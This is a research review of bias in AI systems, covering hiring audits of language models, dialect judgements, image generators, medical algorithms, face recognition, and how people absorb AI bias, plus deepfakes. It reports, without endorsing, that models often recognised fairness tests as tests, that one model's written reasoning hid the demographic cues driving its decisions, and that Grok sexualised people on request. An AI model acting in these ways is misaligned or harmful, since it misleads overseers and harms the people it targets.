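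Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three open models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They put 120 names on 554 résumés and counted whose résumés came closest to each of 571 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Résumés with white men's names did better than those with Black men's names in every test that compared the two.

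Part of this result came from how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear more often in text than the Black names, to mirror the American population. When they switched to equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The first set is closer to real applications, while the second better isolates race. The study shows bias but has no baseline for measuring amplification.

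It also tested general-purpose models rather than hiring products. Most commercial résumé-screening tools are closed to researchers, and Wilson and Caliskan knew of no outside audit of them for race or sex bias. Applicants suing one vendor, Workday, allege that its software discriminates. But most of the public evidence concerns models that employers could use for screening rather than the tools they buy.

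A later audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), does include a human baseline. It asked 14 models whether to call applicants back, using 24,024 pairs of Black and white names for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. The paper compares this with a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and by that baseline the model amplified employers' bias.

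Whether GPT-3.5-turbo amplified the bias or only reproduced it also depends on the baseline. The 1.6-point figure comes from comparing applicants for similar jobs at the same employer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives a gap of 2.1 points for what appears to be the same experiment, and by that figure the model only reproduced the bias. The safer conclusion is that it reproduced the bias and may have amplified it.

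Newer models gave a different result. The table shows the gaps for five of the 14 models. A positive number means white or male names got more callbacks.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

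None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, two of them only weakly, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. The models that favoured Black names reversed the bias of the employers in the field experiment, and the others roughly removed it. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to train bias out of their models overcorrected at first and then became more balanced. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

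### Why hiring audits disagree

A model can look fair in a simple test and biased in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash résumés along with instructions not to discriminate. In this simple test, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the models chose Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants.

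The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing Meta's language about diversity, which had seemed an obvious cause, made little difference.

An employer could not have found this bias by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or sex they suggested was changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either trait. The study shows bias in the opposite direction from the usual human pattern but doesn't compare the gaps with a human baseline.

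Some of the newest models show almost no bias in short, plain tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. Being first on a list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait, or more.

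This is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without company details. They also used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. Their results rule out more than a very small penalty for Black names in hiring rankings, but are less precise for loans and emergency care.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked later what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equally when only a detail such as a hobby differed, so the equal rankings don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. But such an obvious test can't reveal a preference either, so the researchers relied on rankings in which the candidates'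 qualifications also varied. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), which varies how obvious a test of gender bias is, calls the biases of language models "brittle".

The answer also depends on which decision researchers study. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. On average, every model's estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic", which explains part of the gap. In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The study had no baseline for comparison, so it shows bias but can't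 show whether the models amplify it. Even so, an employer can't assume that a model that favours women for interviews will treat them fairly on pay.

Audits that compare only average wording can also miss bias. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts hardly changed with the applicant's name, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme summaries.

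Adding a name to a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Comparing only the Black names with the nameless résumé could have made a penalty on all names look like racial bias.

Details other than names can also give clues to someone's identity. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants with links to historically Black colleges even when résumés had no names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which nine open models picked up demographic traits from the prose of résumés that had no identifying details. A model that passes a name test may therefore still respond to race or sex in real applications.

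### Making women younger

Compared with the American workforce, image search amplified the age gap between men and women in some industries and reversed it in others. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared online pictures with the American census. The census shows no systematic age difference between working men and women, but women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. In sales, management and one other industry group, the age gap was larger in Google's image results than in any of the census years. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in the census but younger in the pictures.

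The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini in June 2024, write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. Census data show no such age gap in the workforce, so ChatGPT amplified bias relative to the census. Relative to its training data, however, it may only have reproduced, or even reduced, a distortion that was already common online. In the celebrity pictures that the researchers collected from the film database IMDb, for example, women were 6.5 years younger than men.

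When ChatGPT scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it showed a small gender bias that changed direction with age. Young women scored higher than young men, but older men scored highest of all. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, which would add up to about 1.2 points over 30 years.

### Judging speakers by dialect

Language models can be biased against a group's dialect even when they describe the group politely. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked them to judge the speakers. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62.1% of the time. They also chose a death sentence over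 life in prison more often for speakers of African American English (27.7% compared with 22.8%). *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the contrast between how models treated the dialect and how they described the group was especially strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which described African Americans positively when a prompt named their race.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared the models with people. The adjectives that the models linked to the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since the 1930s. This difference could reflect amplification, but it could also reflect the different tasks, because the people described a group that the researchers had named, while the models reacted to a dialect. The study shows that the models are biased, but establishing amplification would require testing how people react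 to the same texts.

The problem persists in models newer than those Hofmann's team tested. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports bias against African American English in both open and commercial models, and finds that it grows when a model compares two texts directly. "Amplifies" here refers to the effect of changing the test, not to a comparison with people or training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* suggests reward models as one possible cause. Companies often train chatbots with these models, which predict which answers people will prefer, and an earlier study found that they often gave lower scores to texts in African American English.

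### Drawing workers and strangers

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated racial and gender imbalances in American occupations. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) notes that explicitly asking for pictures that went against a stereotype had only a limited effect in that study.

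Later tests show that many generators tend to over-represent men in general, as well as exaggerate stereotypes. Contreras collected 965 pictures from 13 commercial generators in mid-2025. The table compares the average share of men in these pictures with American labour data.

| Type of occupation | Men in the workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Mixed | 49.8% | 68.3% |
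| Female-dominated | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The first row shows amplification. The last row shows the opposite, because the pictures of female-dominated jobs include slightly more men than the workforce does, though the difference could be chance. Contreras describes this result as a shortage of men, but the averages contradict that.

The generators differed widely. Compared with the labour data, Amazon's Nova Canvas reduced the imbalance between men and women by 59%, while Runway's Gen-4 increased it by 44%. Contreras's company sells this kind of test, and the samples were small, so the ranking is rough. But the difference between these two is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that designers can avoid amplification.

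Gupta and Brown found a stronger bias toward men in 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion. Even in occupations that mostly employ women, 57.6% of the people in the pictures were men. The models amplified the imbalance in male-dominated jobs and reversed it in many female-dominated ones. On average, women's share of the pictures was 27.1 percentage points below their share of the workforce in version 1.5. The gap grew to 31.2 points in the later SDXL, then fell to 20.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

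Other studies use equal shares as the baseline. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested 30 professions and found a significant departure from an even split in more than 110 of 120 cases. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 often favoured women where other generators favoured men. These results show bias relative to an even split, but they do not show that the generators amplify real imbalances.

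Prompts that don't mention a job can produce even more lopsided results. In January 2026, Balestrio prompted two commercial generators for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "an individual", "a human being" and "someone", 400 times each. Women made up 93.7% of the people Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated, while men made up 70.6% of those OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 generated. Changing the wording could reverse the result. GPT Image generated men 99.2% of the time for "a human being", but women 72.5% of the time for "someone".

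The two generators gave similar results for race. Software classified about 96% of the people they drew as white, and none of the 1,600 people drawn by Gemini as Black. About 75% of Americans are white and 14% are Black, so both generators overrepresented white people compared with the US population, and much more so compared with the world's. The software may have misclassified some faces, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

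Asking for more variety works for some image generators but not others. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a small study of five occupations, found that rewording prompts made the people in images from Google's Imagen 4 much more diverse but barely changed DALL-E 3's output. Grok-2 often overcorrected, replacing one uniform group with another. The results of an audit that uses a single wording therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

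*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent audit, examined 51,300 faces from 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. The prompts never asked for attractive people. Three programs that predict attractiveness rated these faces and photographs of real people. The table shows how much higher white faces scored than Black faces, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores vary).

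| Rating program | Gap in photographs | Gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The gap was larger for generated faces than for photographs, the stated baseline, so this is amplification. The rating programs may be biased toward white faces, but a constant bias would affect both sets of images equally, so it could not explain why the gap grew. The two main programs scored white faces higher than Black faces for every generator. Human ratings agreed only moderately with the programs' scores, so people might see a larger or smaller gap.

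### Medical costs and medical need

Like COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, medical software can be badly biased without amplifying anything in its data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients to study software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by the expected cost of their treatment. Among those whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

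The bias arose because the system predicted patients' costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. The researchers calculated that removing this difference would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software was biased when measured against medical need, but it predicted costs about equally well for both races, so it mostly reproduced an existing inequality in spending. A test that checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have missed this bias. The study is often cited as an example of bias amplification, but it does not show that the software widened the gap in spending.

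There is less evidence of racial bias in how current language models assess patients. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in their emergency cases, but they could have missed a shift of up to about 0.23 places in a ranking of four patients. Even a shift that small could matter to someone waiting for urgent care if it were consistent.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop's camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody. By August 2023, six people in the United States had reported arrests based on false matches, and all six were Black.

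These cases show that false matches can do serious harm, but not how much more often the software fails for Black people. Three of the six arrests took place in Detroit, where most residents are Black, so police there would run many searches for Black suspects even with unbiased software. To calculate error rates by race, researchers would need to know how many searches police ran on people of each race and how many of the matches were wrong.

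Laboratory tests give better evidence of bias. Balestrio's review describes a 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that the rate of false matches could be ten or more times higher for some demographic groups than for others. If the software wrongly matches one in a million photographs of people from one group, police who search a million of those photographs should expect one false match. If the rate for another group is one in 100,000, they should expect ten from a search of the same size.

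*Gender Shades* (2018), another well-known study, is less relevant to these arrests because the programs it tested guessed a person's sex and did not match faces. It found error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women and near zero for lighter-skinned men. The companies it named later reduced those gaps considerably.

The laboratory tests show bias in error rates, and the arrests show how a false match can lead to harm, but neither shows that the software amplifies bias. To test that, researchers would need to compare the software with the methods police would otherwise use, such as eyewitness identification, whose error rates also vary by race.

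## Does working with biased AI make people more biased?

People who work with a biased AI system tend to pick up some of its bias, at least in short experiments. Many do so even after noticing that the system makes mistakes, and some keep making the same errors after they stop getting its advice. But the best evidence from a real workplace shows that recruiters made an AI system's shortlists fairer to women. Human review can therefore reduce a system's bias, but it is an unreliable safeguard because reviewers who pick up the bias can't correct it.

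### Learning to see sad faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a small bias from people to an AI system and back to other people. Their experiments involved 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. That share fell from 57% in the first quarter of the session to 52% in the rest.

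The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. Half of the new arrays were more sad, but the network classified 65% of them that way. The same network was 96% accurate when trained on correct answers, so its design did not cause the skew. Glickman and Sharot suspected that noise, or inconsistency, in the labels caused the amplification, and they tested this with four sets of training labels. Bias here is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" answers exceed 50%.

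| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly tilted | 50% | 3 | 50 |

How much the network amplified the same 3-point bias depended on how noisy the labels were. When the labels were nearly correct, the network could learn from the faces, and the bias stayed at 3 points. It grew to 15 points with noisier labels. When the labels were random, the faces didn't help predict them, so the network gave the slightly more common answer every time.

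Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 more arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs.

More importantly, the share of "more sad" answers rose in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's. It averaged 56.3%, climbing from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Their own judgement had shifted, so they were not simply deferring to the network. They had started without a bias and finished with a larger one than the original group's.

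*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that biases compound in this way with every generation of models. The face experiment supports one round of this process. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new answers, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. It might not, since people absorbed only part of the network's bias.

### Would a human partner do the same?

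Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. A group that had studied the first participants' answers judged 54.8% of arrays as more sad, not significantly different from the first participants' 53%. When another 50 people worked with these human partners, the share of arrays they judged more sad rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

The network was much more biased than the human partners, so this comparison doesn't show that a machine is more persuasive than an equally biased person. Two further groups help separate the effect of the partner's answers from the effect of believing the partner was a person or an AI. One group worked with the network but believed it was a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

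| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (could be chance) | 11% |

Calling the partner an AI made people defer to it nearly twice as often, or more. The bias they learned depended on both the partner's answers and the label. Participants may have assumed that a machine would be better at the task. If so, it was reasonable to learn from it, even though it misled them.

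### Dots and financial managers

People can learn good judgement from a machine in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, and one that made random errors. Again, they gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

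Participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 with the accurate algorithm. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, so they absorbed about a twelfth of its bias. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, and for longer, picked up about 5 points of bias. The first group said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. If people underestimate a biased algorithm's influence, they may find it hard to resist.

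Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. Participants looked at six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

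Participants who saw managers chose white men 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect appeared again in a follow-up experiment.

This experiment is the closest of the three to everyday life, since people often scroll past generated pictures, but its result is also the easiest to explain in other ways. Participants knew they were looking at AI pictures of financial managers and answered the same question about financial managers straight afterwards, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected or taken the pictures as a hint. The result shows that biased pictures can sway an immediate answer, but not that they change what people believe a week later.

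### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Advice about job candidates can have a much larger effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people each picked three of five candidates for jobs such as sales engineer or housekeeper. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were men with résumés of similar quality. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

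Participants did the task once without advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate levels of bias on tests of real language models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Shortlists favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
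| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed no significant racial preference without advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they matched the system's preference almost exactly, and when it was severely biased, they resisted it only a little. The advice therefore amplified bias relative to people's unaided choices, but it did not make them more biased than the system.

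People would probably follow such advice less in a real search than they did in this experiment. The four candidates were about equally good, so people lost nothing by following the AI's recommendation, and they had only four minutes to decide. A recruiter who sees a clearly better candidate has a reason to overrule the system. But real recruiters also hurry, and a small bias can decide who gets an interview when good candidates are closely matched.

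Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them to some extent, making different choices than they did without recommendations. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this finding is tentative.

### After the advice stops

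Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people's judgments return to normal after a biased AI is switched off. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave the correct answer for 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

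The task was easy. In one experiment with 199 people, those who worked alone misclassified 6% of the samples of that type, while those who used the AI misclassified 35%. When the AI's users continued without it, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. They also leaned towards the AI's mistaken answer on new samples that were evenly split between dark and light, which suggests they had learned a rule from the AI as well as copied its answers.

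In a second experiment, the error rate fell only slightly, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Another group did the task in the reverse order and misclassified 7% of the samples while working alone, then 37% once the AI began advising them, so practicing alone first had not protected them. Across both groups, 81% of people said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

Vicente and Matute overstate the result when they describe this as a long-term influence, because the unassisted phase came right after the assisted one and nobody returned the next day. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts. There is some evidence of the effect outside the laboratory. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after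 repeated exposure to a model's predictions, though one case study cannot show how common this is.

### Professionals and real vacancies

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers or students who earned a few pounds or nothing, and their answers affected no real patient or job applicant. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) came closer to working conditions. Its participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of real people to "hire" or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they chose did well at arithmetic or repaid more of the money.

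Some professionals worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. Users of the generic model followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair model's, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

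The professionals did not follow either model very closely. Even when a model clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Their own preferences about sex and nationality also mattered just as much with a model as without one. They resisted advice much more than the participants in the American hiring experiment did, but this did not remove the discrimination. In the European Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination.

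The strongest evidence on the other side comes from real recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the list or ignore it, and could always search the database themselves. The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, so a score of 1 means equal rates and a score below 1 means a lower rate for women.

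| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI system's top suggestions, where recruiters checked the list | 0.71 |
| Those recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Those recruiters then found by searching | 0.88 |
| All those contacted after checking the list | 0.85 |
| All those contacted where recruiters ignored the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters made the AI's selection fairer, and their later searches were fairer still. If they had absorbed the system's bias, those searches should have been less fair than those of recruiters who ignored the list. The scores for vacancies where recruiters used the list also improved over the 27 months, whereas the bias in the face experiment grew with exposure.

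The comparison between the first two rows is the most reliable because they cover the same vacancies. The last two rows cover different vacancies, and recruiters decided when to use the list partly based on the industry and the difficulty of the job, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.81 could come from the kinds of jobs involved. The improvement over time is also hard to interpret, because the AI's top suggestions became fairer too, even without retraining. The pool of candidates had probably changed. Kaya (who works for Jobindex) and Bogers also compared the selections with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a score below 1 is not purely a measure of bias.

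Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and sex from its recruiters, which may explain much of the difference from the experiments. Recruiters who cannot see which candidates are women have less chance to learn that the system favors men. The recruiters also had their own way to find candidates and were accountable for the people they contacted. The study is good evidence that review can work under those conditions, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who see a name, a photograph and a recommendation side by side.

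### What a reviewer can catch

The value of human review depends on what it replaces. In the last experiment of their 2026 paper, Vicente and Matute gave people an AI that was always wrong about one type of tissue sample. People who used it without a warning misclassified 35% of those samples, so they caught about two thirds of its errors. That is much better than letting the AI decide, but people who never saw its advice misclassified only 4%. An organisation that replaced its human decision-makers with an AI and a human reviewer would have made much worse decisions on those samples.

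A second opinion is most useful when its errors are independent of the first. A reviewer who judges each case independently can reveal a system's bias by disagreeing with it, but a reviewer who has learned that bias makes the same mistakes, so they go unnoticed. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's output does not fully solve this, because participants in the face and dot experiments did so every time and still became more biased.

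Warnings have mixed results. Vicente and Matute told some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In their last experiment, this barely helped while the AI was on, with error rates of 32% for people who got the warning and 35% for those who didn't. After the AI was turned off, the rates were 15% and 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The researchers conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over, which may be right, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups after the AI was turned off was not statistically significant.

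Specific wording may work better. In an earlier experiment with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the critical samples, compared with 20% for those who read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct and 29% for those who read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was clearly more than chance, and only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase.

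How a deployer organises the work also affects how well people catch AI errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for every error they flagged. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors, but the experiment could not randomly assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. The task had nothing to do with race or sex, but the same incentive to accept the AI's output could arise in hiring if managers had to write a justification for each recommendation they rejected but not for those they accepted.

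The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not in itself improve the outcome, and that deployers should not use that person to escape accountability. Reviewers' agreement with a system is also poor evidence that the system is fair. If a manager accepts 95% of its recommendations, the recommendations may be good, or the manager may have adopted the system's biases. To find out, a deployer could ask people who have never seen the system's advice to judge a sample of the same cases.

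## Who is harmed most, and where do the two harms meet?

Women far outnumber men in the sexual deepfakes that researchers can trace, and people aged 60 and over lose more money to online crime than any other age group. Impersonation and bias also meet less visibly when detectors and identity checks make more mistakes with some groups than others, and when language models pose as members of a group, often producing a caricature of it.

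### Sexual deepfakes

Some of the best counts cover politicians, because researchers can check a whole parliament and compare women with men who hold the same job. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. About one woman in 14 was "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, compared with one man in 500. After adjusting for age, prominence, political leaning and other differences, Shultz found that women were still 33 times more likely than men to be affected.

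The term "associated with" covers more than confirmed fake images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, including about one in six of the women. Only eight members, all women, had fake sexual images still online. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudifier, an app that makes a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. Some other results were old search records that might point to a deleted picture or to one that never existed. The audits are therefore better evidence of who is exposed to this abuse than of how many people have been depicted.

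Most victims outside politics are also women. Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes* reports that in 2025, a South Korean state centre that supports victims helped about 45 times as many women as men in cases of faked or edited sexual images, and 91% of the victims in these cases were in their teens or twenties. In cases where sexual material was distributed, the ratio was only five to one. Men may be less willing to ask for help, but that would probably affect both ratios, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

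The demand for deepfakes shows a similar pattern. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found about nine paid requests for deepfakes of women for every one of a man on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Most of these requests were labeled "safe for work", so not all were openly sexual. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports small-scale evidence that most downloadable deepfake image models are made to depict women.

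Grok kept producing sexualised pictures after X announced restrictions in January 2026. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) analysed 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had made an image. It confirmed 1,526 cases in which Grok had sexualised a person at a user's request, and 80.9% of the people targeted looked feminine. The fifth of users who made more than one such request accounted for 56% of the cases. A few of the requests may have been consensual, since 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture.

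Women are not the main targets of deepfakes in general. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) counted 1,528 male and 445 female targets in a collection of videos made for various purposes.

In two surveys of the public, by contrast, more men than women reported abuse involving digitally altered or AI-made images of them. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), researchers asked 16,693 adults in ten countries whether anyone had digitally altered an image to show them in a nude or sexual way without their permission. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes a later survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, which covered making AI-generated images, sharing them and threatening to release them.

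| Source | What it covers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shultz | National parliamentarians linked to deepfake pornography | 138 | 9 |
| Shultz and colleagues | Members of the European Parliament linked to it | 46 | 4 |
| Asia Business Daily | South Korean cases of faked or edited sexual images | 1,581 | 35 |
| *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* | Paid requests for deepfakes | 289 | 31 |
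| *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* | Adults reporting an altered sexual image | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| Xinhua | Adults reporting AI image abuse | 3.8% | 10.2% |

The audits and the surveys probably measure different things. An audit finds pictures on public websites, while a survey also picks up private threats, crude jokes between friends and pictures that never reached the internet. But a survey misses fakes that the victim doesn't know about, and women may be the targets of more of those. A few careless or joking answers can also change a survey's estimate a lot when the true rate is low.

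Women reported worse effects in both surveys. In the ten-country survey, which covered several kinds of image abuse, women were more likely to feel angry, humiliated or afraid, while men were more likely to say they were fine with it or found it funny or flattering. In the same survey, 38.5% of LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced some form of image abuse, compared with 20.5% of others. Women seem to bear most of the public exposure and the more serious effects, but the surveys don't support the common claim that nearly all victims are women.

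UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate comes from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 of the children interviewed there. UNICEF's statement does not give separate figures for girls and boys.

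### Older people and fraud

Americans aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the $893 million in AI-tagged losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, a large share but close to their share of losses from all internet crime. The table shows this age group's share of each total.

| Type of crime | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 20% | 37% |
| AI-tagged complaints | 14% | 39% |
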